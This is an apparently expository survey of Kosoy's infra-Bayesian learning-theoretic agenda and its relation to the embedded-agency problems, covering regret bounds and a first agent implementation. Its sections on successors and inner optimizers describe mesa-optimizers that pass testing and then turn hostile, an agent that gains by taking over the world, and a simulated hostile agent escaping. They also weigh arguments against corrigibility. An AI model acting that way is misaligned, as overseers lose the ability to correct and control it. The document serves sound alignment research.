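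Kosoy proposes a measure of agency that penalizes contrived goals. It takes a goal and a prior, finds the length of the shortest program that does at least as well by them as the system does, and subtracts the length of the goal and prior. The system's score is the highest result over all goals and priors. Suppose a system's behavior takes 1,000 bits to describe. The goal "behave exactly like this" also takes about 1,000 bits, so it gives a score near zero. If another goal and prior take 200 bits together, and the shortest program that does as well by them takes 900, they give a score of 700. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that a powerful agent might score low, because a program that searches very thoroughly for the best action can be short. Kosoy agreed and called this version a toy model. A realistic one would have to count computing time as well as length.

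Kosoy says that AIXI's reliance on maximizing expected utility is not a problem. Theorems by John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage show that anyone whose preferences meet a few plausible conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of something. Critics often attack the conditions one by one. Kosoy treats the theorems as evidence, not proof, and gives more weight to the success of the fields built on expected utility, such as game theory and control theory. Experiments that show people choosing irrationally don't change her mind, because people who learn that they have been irrational usually change what they do, which suggests that the irrationality comes from limits on their thinking.

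Kosoy's theory replaces expected values with worst cases, which may seem at odds with this position. She answers that infra-Bayesian choice is still expected-utility maximization in a zero-sum game against Murphy. That is correct, but the agent's own choices don't look like expected-utility maximization. In the urn of unknown composition, it values a ticket on red and a ticket on black both at nothing, which no single probability of red can justify. Her better argument is that she would depart from expected utility only when a concrete problem requires it, and that non-realizability was such a problem.

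### Password games

Some of Kosoy's questions arise only when we ask how fast an agent learns. Suppose an agent types a password of $n+1$ binary digits into a terminal, one digit per step. The right password leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays. A wrong password sends the agent back to the beginning, and every other state gives no reward. There is no trap, because the agent can always try again.

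One would hope for a regret bound of the form

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\tilde O\big(K^\alpha\,\tau^\beta\,T^\delta\big),\qquad \delta<1$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment. The diameter $\tau$ is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another if it takes the best route. The symbol $\tilde O$ ignores constants and logarithmic factors. The bound says that an agent should learn a simple environment quickly if it can move around it easily.

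The password game is simple and easy to move around, but no agent can learn it quickly. With 40 binary digits there are about 1.1 trillion passwords. In a trillion steps the agent can try 25 billion of them, so it has about a 2% chance of finding the right one. An agent that knew the password would collect almost a trillion, so the expected regret is nearly that much. $K$ is about 40 and $\tau$ is at most 80, so with $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\delta=1/2$ the bound would allow a regret of only about 3 billion. Raising $\alpha$ and $\beta$ helps only up to some password length, because the number of passwords doubles with every digit and eventually outgrows any power of the length.

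No agent could do better, so Kosoy blames the guarantee. She proposes separating the structure of an environment from its random details. A short program describes how the terminal works, and the password is a random input to that program, which can be found only by trying passwords. The agent should have to learn the program quickly, but its ignorance of the password should count as chance within the environment. Regret disappeared in the same way from the panel with buttons to Heaven and Hell, when a coin inside the environment decided where the buttons led. In the password game, someone who knows only how the terminal works also has to guess, so an agent that guesses need not have much regret by comparison.

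A Bayesian who only maximizes expected reward behaves the same way whichever uncertainty counts as chance, and so has no reason to care about the distinction. Demski and Garrabrant's list has no problem of this kind. They say that the answers they are looking for "don't need to run", and they don't ask how many steps an embedded agent should take to learn something.

### The two lists side by side

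| Problem | Demski and Garrabrant | Kosoy's agenda by 2023 | What the agenda does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizability | "the real world isn't in the agent's hypothesis space" | "Nonrealizability", with infra-Bayesianism as the main response | Keeps the question |
| Logical uncertainty | Combine "the world of logic with the world of probability" | An agent that learns what programs output | Changes it |
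| Ontological crises | Valued objects "turn out not to be a part of 'better' models" | "Value ontology": goals about things the agent doesn't observe | Changes it |
| Naturalized induction | World-models "which include yourself" | "Cartesian privilege" | Keeps it |
| Observer selection | "how many copies of yourself exist" | No problem of its own; a relative of Newcomb's problem | Changes it |
| Action counterfactuals | Considering an action one can prove one won't take | Each hypothesis covers every policy | Changes it |
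| Observation counterfactuals | "if different facts had been observed" | The best policy chosen in advance, where an agent could learn it | Keeps part of it |
| Self-modification and trust in successors | Trust a future self without predicting "precisely" what it will do | Learning about one's own computations, "a form of self-improvement" | Sets trust aside |
| Corrigibility | A successor should "allow (or even help with) modifications" | "a not especially natural concept" | Sets it aside |
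| Inner optimizers | Don't "spin up adversarial optimizers" | "a hypothesis that the user would not have endorsed" | Changes it |

The agenda stays closest to the 2018 questions about world-models, but even there it changes the problem of ontological crises. Demski and Garrabrant worry about an agent whose goals refer to things that turn out not to exist under a better theory. Kosoy wants to state goals so that no discovery about physics can cause this, by making them refer either to programs, as physicalism does, or to hidden states of the world. But a description of hidden states can itself rule out some observations, and Kosoy asks why the real world should agree with a description that merely reflects what the agent values. She therefore looks for "undogmatic" descriptions, which are compatible with anything the agent might see, and has since found ways to construct them, some with finitely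 many states.

For counterfactuals, the crucial issue is who separates the agent from its world. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a decision problem looks easy from outside because we can imagine putting a different agent into it. They say that by then we have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". A law in infra-Bayesianism gives a set of possibilities for every policy, so it is already a world with such a hole. The results on Newcomb-like problems therefore take for granted the step that puzzles Demski and Garrabrant most. Physicalism comes closer to addressing that step, because its hypotheses don't mark out the agent and it locates the hole by determining what depends on the agent's own program.

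### Copies of an agent

Observer selection is not on the 2023 list, but Kosoy has worked out how a learning agent might handle it. Suppose a robot in state 0 always moves to state 1, while a robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in each state. Starting from one robot in state 0, there are two robots after two steps, and half remember the sequence 0, 1, 0. After three steps there are three robots, and a third remember starting with that sequence. The share is 2/5 after four steps and 3/8 after five. Because the share keeps changing, no ordinary probability distribution over histories is right for a randomly chosen robot at every step.

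In this example the share settles at about 0.38, but it need not settle on one value once the robots have choices. Suppose a fair coin sends each robot to state 0 or state 1, and the robots then take one of two actions. The first duplicates only the robots in state 0, and the second duplicates only those in state 1. If all the robots always take the first action, two thirds of them will remember any given toss as having led to state 0, compared with one third if they always take the second. The apparent odds of a past toss therefore depend on what the robots do later, as if the toss had depended on a prediction of their policy.

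Infra-Bayesianism can treat this as a Newcomb-like problem. Murphy picks a time and guesses the policy the robots will follow until then. He then selects a random robot from the resulting population, and the agent lives through that robot's history. If the agent contradicts the guess, it goes to Nirvana. Kosoy argues that if this hypothesis is learnable, the average robot learns it and so does well at late times. She expected the guarantee to equal the best possible average reward but had not checked this. The argument works for any fixed way of weighting the robots, so she concludes that an agent doesn't have to decide how to count minds. Under physicalism, however, identical copies count once. The agenda has two answers to the question about copies, and how they relate is still unclear.

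Exact copies that play a game against each other present a related problem. If they have different roles, each can treat the others as predictors of its own behavior. Murphy must then foresee what the agent would do in every role before anyone knows which role it has. The best policy maximizes a weighted sum of the payoffs in each role. The agents can't learn the weights from experience, so the weights come from the prior, which in effect contains a notion of fairness.

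### Learning what programs do

Kosoy's standards differ most clearly from those of the 2018 list on logical uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicts, but a reasoner that hasn't worked out what a hypothesis implies doesn't know what it predicts. No computable set of probabilities agrees with everything that a rich enough mathematical theory implies. A Bayesian that updates on each new proof therefore has no correct hypothesis to find, and its beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

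Their best example of progress is logical induction, which Garrabrant and several colleagues published in 2016. Bayesians usually justify their rules by showing that nobody can sell a person who follows them a set of bets certain to lose money. Nobody can be safe from all such bets without knowing every consequence of their beliefs, so logical induction requires safety only from those that a reasonably quick computation could find.

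Kosoy's counterpart is the metacognitive agent, which can run programs as well as act, like the agent in her reply to Demski. The warehouse robot, for example, could simulate a stack of crates before moving one. The agent learns about programs just as it learns about crates, and its beliefs about each can depend on its beliefs about the other.

If the world is computable, this arrangement lets a small agent have an exact description of it and be uncertain only about what the description implies, because the hypothesis "the world behaves like program P" is short even if P would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Demski and Garrabrant had already raised this possibility with the example of an agent that knows the true physics but can only roughly infer its consequences, and Kosoy turns it into a design. Non-realizability remains, but it now concerns mathematics, because no computable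 hypothesis can be right about every program. The agent can also experiment on programs with little risk of traps, apart from exceptions such as code that exploits a hardware flaw.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises four objections to logical induction as a basis for such an agent. Logical induction guarantees good beliefs, whereas Kosoy wants a guarantee about achieving goals in the world. Its guarantee applies only in the limit, with no useful convergence rate, because it learns from a fixed list of theorems instead of choosing what to compute. She thinks learning this way must be "astronomically inefficient". Logical induction also doesn't account for how much computation it uses, and it doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

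Demski and Garrabrant call logical induction an early attempt, so they would hardly be surprised that it is incomplete. The complaints about its speed and the computation it needs concern properties that their survey didn't require. The first complaint reflects a disagreement about what the problem is. Demski and Garrabrant ask what characterizes good reasoning about mathematics when one can't know all the consequences of one's beliefs. For Kosoy, a belief about a program is good if it helps the agent act well, and the agent needs no separate standard.

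In 2023 she had no metacognitive agent that met her own standard, but she suggested a starting point. Existing algorithms can learn an unknown automaton (a simple machine with finitely many states) using two kinds of query. The learner can run the machine on an input of its choice, or it can propose a complete description and receive a counterexample if the description is wrong. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of states. An agent can make the first kind of query by running a program. For the second, it can keep predicting the program's outputs from its current description and treat each wrong prediction as a counterexample. The agent then makes a limited number of mistakes before its predictions are right. Extending this from automata to planning in a complicated world is an open problem.

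### Successors and corrigibility

Demski and Garrabrant's worry about successors comes from an agent's relation to its own future. A person visiting a new city plans a route but not every step, and trusts their later self to work out the rest. Such trust is difficult for formal agents. If an agent trusts its successor because the successor reasons as it does, Löb's theorem leads to inconsistency. An agent that trusts its successor without a reason can put off a task forever, since the task can always be done later.

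Kosoy's 2023 list doesn't include the problem of trust. In the 2021 AXRP interview, she treated an agent that reasons about itself as another case of non-realizability. The metacognitive agent may also learn facts about programs that improve its own learning algorithm. If a regret bound covers the agent's whole life, its later selves must do well, whether or not it had grounds to trust them. But such a bound doesn't answer Demski and Garrabrant's question of how an agent could recognize a good successor before handing over control.

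Corrigibility is the only item on the 2018 list that Kosoy explicitly argues against pursuing. She thinks it is not a natural concept, which makes it especially hard to formalize and therefore to build. She allows that weak versions might work, such as a "Hippocratic" principle, roughly that an AI should do no harm by its user's own standards.

She has also given a reason to think that more sophisticated agents will be harder to correct. One proposal for keeping an AI safe is to make it discount the future steeply, so that long-term schemes are worth nothing to it. A physicalist agent cares about which inputs its program runs on, wherever and whenever it runs. Steep discounting would make it care mostly about runs with short inputs, and a run a century from now would count as much as one today, so the agent could gain from first taking over the world and then running its program on whatever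 short inputs it liked.

As an alternative to corrigibility, she proposes an AI that pursues its user's goals. She counts an AI as aligned if it maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI can still know more than the user, because it starts from the same beliefs and then sees more evidence. In her proposed design, which she called Physicalist Superimitation in 2023 and later renamed Computational Superimitation, the AI uses the bridge transform to determine which programs are running under each hypothesis about the universe, and the agency measure to determine which of those programs are agents. It identifies the user as the agent in a tight causal loop with it early on, as when the two are alone in a room and can each see what the other does. It then infers the user's goals and pursues them.

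Some of these steps respond directly to questions in the 2018 survey. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a machine could reliably pick out "humans" in the world. They also imagine a drug that makes people want nothing but the drug, which an AI might hand out because such people are easy to satisfy. Kosoy's AI would learn only from the user as they were before the AI began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing the user.

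The weak point is the inference of goals. Kosoy notes that the measure would identify a user's goals perfectly only if the user already pursued them perfectly, and then an AI that knew no more than the user couldn't help. For real people the inference is inexact, and the errors could cancel out the gains from the AI's greater ability. She hopes to solve this by giving the AI more computing power than the user. But if errors remain, the user would want to be able to correct the AI, and her criterion doesn't require the AI to allow it. The difficulty of formalizing a concept is a good reason to look for another route to safety, but a safeguard is still needed in case that route fails.

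### Inner optimizers as bad hypotheses

Demski and Garrabrant fear that an inner optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer, might behave well throughout testing and turn hostile once it is in use. They show that testing gives little protection, because the longest delay before the first bad output, among programs of a given length that eventually produce one, grows faster than any computable function of that length. They also mention research on avoiding traps, because a hostile program can time a single error to do the most damage.

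Kosoy restates inner misalignment in terms of learning theory, mostly as a mismatch between the AI's beliefs and the user's. A learning algorithm finds hypotheses, and a hostile program is a hypothesis that contains a hostile agent. The danger is that the AI comes to believe this hypothesis when the user would not have. An AI whose starting beliefs are close enough to the user's would not be misled in this way. One example of the mismatch is Christiano's simulation attack. Another is a metacognitive agent that is certain that running programs never has side effects, and so might simulate a hostile agent that then escapes.

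This raises the question of why an AI and a user who start with similar beliefs would continue to agree. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents will keep agreeing if they live in the same universe and share most of their evidence, whereas Cartesian agents may still disagree. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob, so that someone in another universe has more reason to simulate her surroundings than his. If both are Cartesian agents, Alice would give far more weight than Bob to being in a simulation. But if Alice watches Bob closely, anyone who simulates what she sees has to simulate him too. A physicalist Bob would count himself as present in that simulation, so he and Alice would give it similar weight.

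Kosoy considers the objection that a crude imitation of the user, which the user would not count as themself, might fool the AI. She answers that the imitation would have to be good enough for the AI not to notice, and that the AI's test for agents could accept crude copies as well. The conjecture is unproven and helps only if people reason like physicalist agents, which she leaves open. Where the AI can learn from its mistakes, small differences between its prior and the user's will stop mattering, but in traps, where one mistake is final, they may not.

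The translation covers less than Demski and Garrabrant's original problem. They also worry about parts of an agent that are not hypotheses, such as a subsystem built to make money that pursues money at the expense of everything else. When a developer trains a neural network, nobody writes down a prior, and what training finds need not correspond to a belief comparable to the user's. Kosoy's answer requires starting with a learning algorithm that has known hypotheses and a proven guarantee. She also hopes that descriptive agent theory will help explain how training or evolution produces agents by accident.

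### Who cites whom

Demski and Garrabrant list 63 references, none by Kosoy, and describe their problems as largely a "refactoring" of Soares and Fallenstein's earlier agenda. References in the other direction begin in 2020, when Diffractor and Kosoy named embedded agency among the possible applications of infra-Bayesianism, "more speculatively at this stage". The next year, Kosoy told the AXRP podcast that embedded agency, which MIRI was promoting as an important problem, was "closely related to non-realizability", and that she had a programme for applying her theory to it. But she did not accept that non-realizability depends on embeddedness. When one reader summarized infra-Bayesianism as a response to the missing boundary between agent and environment, she replied that an environment could be too complex to model precisely even if the boundary were clean.

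*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites Demski and Garrabrant's survey only for Cartesian privilege, where Kosoy calls it "related prior work". She also cites Garrabrant's later work on other topics and suspects a formal connection between her test for agents and his Cartesian Frames, a mathematical account of the ways to divide a world into agent and environment. The *Learning-Theoretic Agenda Reading List*, which is for newcomers, also includes a paper from the MIRI tradition, Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory*, under the heading "Agent foundations".

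Demski reviewed a draft of the 2023 article, but his comments are not public. His published exchanges with Kosoy are about decision theory, and she used at least one of his ideas in her work. She later described the metacognitive framework as a realization of that idea, with computing resources replacing repeated rounds, so that an agent can reach in a single game the conclusions it would otherwise learn by playing many times. The account of Garrabrant's disagreement with Kosoy over reflective consistency comes from her.

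Matolcsi, who studied the theory closely and criticized it, commented on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* to thank Kosoy for a summary of the agenda's goals that had been "sorely missing". Until then he had told people to read *Embedded Agency* "for the motivating questions", and now he could recommend her article too.

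## 2024 to 2026: regret bounds and a first implementation

The theorems on infra-bandits and predictors apply to agents with very long lives, without a bound on how long. An agent that needs a trillion rounds to find the better lever still counts as learning. Learning theorists therefore look for a rate, which is how fast regret grows with the number of rounds and the size of the hypothesis class. Kosoy proved her first rate for credal sets in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). A shorter journal version appeared in 2025 under the same title.

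Tian and colleagues had already proved a bound of this kind in 2021, but presented it as a result about zero-sum games. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, the post that announced the thesis, Kosoy says that her result mainly adds confidence that infra-Bayesianism is viable. If learning a credal set took vastly more observations than learning a single distribution, the theory would fail whether or not anyone could implement it.

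### Bandits with credal sets

Kosoy's example is a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. Residents of one neighborhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The total number of leisure trips is the same on average every day, and so is the number of trips on the third road. Nobody can predict how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema, because that depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves.

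Suppose there are 800 leisure trips and 500 trips on the third road. If every light is red for 40 seconds and green for 40, a driver waits 10 seconds per junction on average, and the total wait is 18,000 seconds however the leisure trips are split between the beach and the cinema. If the city instead gives beach drivers 60 seconds of green and 20 of red, and cinema drivers the reverse, the total is 14,500 seconds if everyone goes to the beach and 30,500 if everyone goes to the cinema, so the even setting has the better guarantee.

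This is an infra-bandit in which each way of setting the lights is an arm $x$, and a hypothesis $H$ gives every arm its credal set. Regret is again measured against the best guarantee, but now over a fixed number $N$ of rounds. If $\mathrm{ME}_H[r\mid x]$ is the lowest expected reward of an arm, the regret of a policy $\varphi$ is

$$\mathrm{ERg}_H(\varphi;N)=N\max_x\mathrm{ME}_H[r\mid x]-\min_{\nu}\mathbb{E}_{\varphi,\nu}\Big[\sum_{n<N}r(x_n,y_n)\Big]$$

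where $\nu$ ranges over everything an adversary could do without leaving the credal sets. The city doesn't know the numbers 800 and 500, so it has to learn them while it sets the lights.

The two classical theories of bandits don't fit this problem. The stochastic theory assumes that each arm has a fixed distribution, which the shifting leisure trips violate. The adversarial theory lets rewards change arbitrarily, but it requires either a limited number of arms or a reward that varies smoothly from one arm to the next. The reward might not vary smoothly here, because drivers might change their habits abruptly when a red light passes some length.

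Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough, discards the hypotheses that fit the average badly, and repeats. This optimism adds little regret. While the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis, the algorithm earns at least that hypothesis's guarantee, which is no lower than the true one's, and when they stop fitting, the set shrinks.

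For this to work quickly, the hypotheses have to consist of equations, such as "the leisure trips average 800". The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version without chance, where a hypothesis is a list of 10 numbers and each observation imposes a linear equation on the list. An observation that contradicts the current hypothesis then removes at least one dimension from the space of remaining hypotheses, so the agent can be wrong at most 10 times. An inequality only cuts off part of the space and leaves its dimension unchanged. Laws like the bird's, under which a lever yields at least 0.6, are therefore often hard to learn when there are many levers. Kosoy discovered this in her early attempts at a proof.

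Her main theorem bounds the regret by

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N+C\,D_Z^2\Big)$$

where $D_Z$ is the dimension of the hypothesis space, $D_W$ is the number of equations that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome of an arm, and $C$ is the range of the reward. A hundred times as many rounds bring only about ten times the regret. The number of arms doesn't appear at all.

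The parameters $S$ and $R$ have no counterpart in the classical theory. $S$ is a generalized sine that measures the angle at which a hypothesis's equations meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible average outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis restricts them to a straight line across it. If the line passes 0.6 from the center, $S$ is 0.8. If it passes 0.995 from the center, $S$ is 0.1. When $S$ is small, a small error in the line's estimated position moves its endpoints a long way, and the worst case may lie at an endpoint. $R$ is a generalized condition number. It is large when a deviation that would be obvious under one arm or hypothesis would be barely detectable under another.

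Kosoy showed in the thesis, with examples, that no power-law bound can omit these parameters. Credal sets that fix a single conditional probability, such as the chance of one symptom given another, have $S=1$, the best possible value.

Even with $S=1$, the square-root bound can be too weak to use. Kosoy gives the example of a doctor who adjusts a patient's drugs every month, with $D_Z=10$, $D_W=5$, $S=1$ and $R$ at most 12. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is about $4{,}600\sqrt N$. If each month's reward lies between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed $N$, so the bound gives no information until $N$ passes 21 million months. The algorithm may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

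Some of the looseness in the regret bound comes from the proof. Ordinary stochastic linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of the arm, are a special case with $S=1$, $R\le 2$ and $D_W=1$. For these bandits the theorem gives $\tilde O(D^2\sqrt N)$ in dimension $D$, but Dani and colleagues proved in 2008 that $\tilde O(D\sqrt N)$ is possible. Kosoy listed this gap among the open problems.

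### A general measure of difficulty

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) closed that gap with a single theory that covers many kinds of decision. It builds on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary models. A sensible agent picks actions that either do well or reveal which model is wrong, and the coefficient measures how much regret the agent must risk while the remaining models are still hard to tell apart.

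In the new version, a model $M$ gives each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$, and $f^M(a)$ is the lowest expected reward over that set. The agent has a current estimate $\bar M$ and draws its action from a distribution $p$. The coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_{p}\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu,p}\big[\max_{a'}f^M(a')-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu,p}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

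Here $\mu$ assigns the models in the class $\mathcal H$ weights that sum to at most 1. $D$ is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, from the estimate to the nearest distribution that the model allows. This distance is one-sided: if a model allows any chance of a seed from 0.6 upward, an estimate of 0.8 is at distance zero from it.

A bird might know that one of its two levers guarantees 0.6 seeds per step, but not which one, and that the other may do anything. It currently estimates that both give 0.4. Either lever would then give 0.2 less per step than the guarantee, but stepping on a lever also tests the model in which that lever has the guarantee. The squared distance between chances of 0.4 and 0.6 is about 0.02, so if the bird picks each lever half the time, each model is on average 0.01 away. With $\varepsilon^2=0.001$, the weights can add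 up to at most about 0.1, and the coefficient is about 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the bird only used the left lever, it would never test the right one, and the coefficient would be the full 0.2.

An algorithm called Estimations to Decisions updates the estimate every round and draws an action from the best $p$. Over $T$ rounds, its regret under any true model satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}\;\le\;2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$$

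where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ is the coefficient for the worst possible estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total squared distance between the estimates and the true model stays below $\beta$, and the total amount by which the estimates overstate the reward stays below $\alpha$.

The second quantity isn't needed for ordinary models, because accurate estimates can't be much too optimistic, but with credal sets they can be. Suppose a true model allows any reward of 0.7 or more, the lever pays 0.8, and the estimate is 0.9. The estimate is compatible with the model, but it is 0.1 too high.

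Appel and Kosoy produce the estimates with an imaginary prediction market, an idea they trace partly to Garrabrant and his colleagues' work on logical induction. Each model has a bettor who reliably makes money when that model is true and the market's odds are far from the model's. An additional, pessimistic bettor makes money when the market overstates the reward. The odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can keep winning for long. With a million models and $\delta=0.01$, $\beta$ is about 19, however many rounds there are. Over 10,000 rounds, $\alpha$ is about 470, or 0.047 per round.

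The coefficient also largely settles which classes are learnable, which the 2020 theory left open. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and a good estimator exists, regret grows no faster than $T^{1-\delta}$ for some $\delta > 0$. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve this. The bounds don't settle the cases in between. The table shows how regret grows with $T$, leaving out the contribution from estimation.

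| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | none |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

For the linear bandits in the thesis, the new bound grows with $D_Z$ instead of $D_Z^2$, which matches the classical result. By the same rough estimate, the doctor's bound becomes informative after about 72,000 months, or 6,000 years.

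### Robust Markov decision processes

A bandit has no state for the agent's actions to change, whereas most of what a robot does changes its situation. In a robust Markov decision process, each state and action determine a credal set over the next state and reward, and nature can pick any distribution from that set at each step. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects around it fairly well, but the behavior of the people around it can only be described by a set of distributions, and may depend on how the robot has treated them.

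Most earlier research on such processes trains the agent in a simulator and then asks it to cope with small deviations from the simulation. Here the agent has no simulator and learns from the world directly. It plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $\mathcal S$ states and $\mathcal A$ actions, and Appel and Kosoy prove that some algorithm has regret

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{\mathcal S^3\mathcal A\,T}\big)$$

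The bound of Tian and colleagues grows as $T^{2/3}$, so the new bound is better in the long run, but it depends more heavily on the number of states. With rewards on the same scale, the new bound is smaller only when $T$ exceeds about $\mathcal S^7\mathcal A$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes.

Tian and colleagues also gave a reason to measure regret against the worst-case guarantee. They found robust processes in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Measuring against the guarantee avoids this, and the agent can still do better in a favorable environment, as long as some true model in its class guarantees more.

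Neither the thesis nor the 2025 paper works out a Newcomb-like problem, though the general framework can represent some of them. In a robust process, a single action is the agent's whole policy for an episode, and the credal set may depend on that policy. The framework can therefore represent a predictor that foresees the policy for the current round, including the one in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The rate would depend on the hypothesis class. If the class assumed nothing about how policies relate, the agent would have to try them one by one.

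The new theorems require sets of complete probability distributions, so they don't cover Gelb's translation of these problems, which uses contradictions that leave probabilities adding up to less than 1. The theorems also don't use the infra-Bayesian update rule, whose results carry scales and constants, and *linear infra bayesian bandits* lists extending them to such results as an open question. Physicalist hypotheses fall outside the theorems for the same reason, and their loss depends on which programs the universe runs, so no regret bound covers them yet. The setting also has no traps, because every episode starts afresh.

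The algorithms have a regret bound for every hypothesis in the class, without averaging over a prior, so they are not really Bayesian. This is why Kosoy put "imprecise" in her title instead of "infra-Bayesian".

### Computing time

These bounds depend on the number of observations and ignore computing time. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can match their rate for robust processes. For linear bandits, Kosoy suspects that a fast algorithm exists but nobody has taken the time to find it.

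Her recent theoretical papers approach the problem through the simpler task of prediction. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies a learner that may name several possible answers. The learner is right if one of them is correct and the true hypothesis rules out none of them. If the true hypothesis is the old example, in which every even bit is 0 and the odd bits are unpredictable, the learner should name only 0 for an even bit and both values for an odd one. Naming both values for an even bit would count as a mistake. For every hypothesis class, the best possible number of mistakes in $N$ rounds stays bounded, grows like $\sqrt N$ or grows like $N$, up to logarithmic factors.

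The 2026 papers aim at the "frugal universal prior" on Kosoy's list of problems, or at least at its first ingredient, a measure of simplicity that a fast algorithm can use. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives fast algorithms for predicting highly repetitive sequences. One of its measures of complexity is the size of the smallest automaton that computes each symbol of a sequence from its position. Two states are enough for the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001, because a symbol is 1 exactly when its position has an odd number of ones in binary. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, which has three ones, so the symbol at position 13 is 1.

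The first algorithm for such sequences concerned automata that read the digits of the position from left to right. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction II*, adds one for automata that read from right to left. If the automaton has $m$ states and reads digits in base $k$, the algorithm makes at most

$$O\big(km\,\log(km)\,\log n\big)$$

mistakes on the first $n$ symbols. For a million symbols of the Thue–Morse sequence, that is about 160 times a constant. Solomonoff's predictor learns a far wider range of sequences but nobody can compute it, and deep networks predict very well in practice but come without strong proven limits on their mistakes. Kosoy wants both the speed and the proof, at the price of a narrower class.

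Her second algorithm in the same paper covers a wider class of sequences by using a more general measure that needs no choice of base. It makes $O(m\log n)$ mistakes in polynomial time, but she found no useful limit on how much of the past it has to store. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) examines this tradeoff between efficiency and the range of sequences covered. All three papers concern deterministic sequences, and the predictor takes no actions, so their results don't yet apply to an agent that has to plan.

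### The first working agent

During a mentoring program, Manish Aryal and fourteen colleagues, most of them at universities, wrote the first software that acts on infra-Bayesian beliefs. They published the code with *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

Their agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of pairs, each made up of a scaled distribution and a constant. The full set of pairs is infinite, but only its corners can affect the worst case, so the program keeps only those. The update rule is linear and never creates new corners, so the list doesn't grow. The agent can mix hypotheses with weights, like a Bayesian, or pool them without weights and assume the worst among them. At every step it computes the worst-case value of each policy in a grid of candidates and samples an action from the best one.

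The first test compared the program with a standard Bayesian agent. When the infradistribution has a single member, there is no worst case to choose, so the two theories should agree. Aryal's team ran both agents on four two-armed bandits with the same random seeds, and their regret and arm-choice curves matched exactly.

In the second test, the chance of a reward changes at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees a chance of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, when arm 1 has a chance of 0.7 and arm 2 has a chance of 0.4. A Bayesian agent that settles on arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 per step. But the Bayesian agents in this test were certain of one corner of the permitted range, and the team acknowledges that a uniform prior over the whole range would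 also have chosen arm 2.

The agent stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 keeps giving higher rewards. The team defends this behavior on the grounds that an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive. The behavior also follows from giving the agent only one law. A second law, under which arm 1 gives a reward of at least 0.6, would give the agent a reason to test that arm.

The third test is Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor knows the probability $p$ with which the agent takes one box. If its accuracy is $\alpha$, it predicts one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$. The agent earns 10 dollars times that probability, plus 1 dollar whenever it takes both boxes:

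$$10\big[p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\big]+(1-p)=(11-10\alpha)+p\,(20\alpha-11)$$

An agent that always takes one box ($p=1$) earns $10\alpha$, and one that always takes both ($p=0$) earns $11-10\alpha$. These are equal at $\alpha=0.55$. Above this accuracy the agent should always take one box, and below it always both. In simulations, the agent switched at this threshold and earned the best possible average.

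This is a weak test of the theory because the program contains the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the formula above. The paper acknowledges that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". Murphy has no choice to make either, and any program that compared the expected payoffs of whole policies would do the same. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied had to discover the payoffs by acting, so the test doesn't show that an infra-Bayesian learner would succeed where they fail. The team reports that the agent also does as well as possible in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, some versions of which call for a random choice.

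### Safe worlds and risky ones

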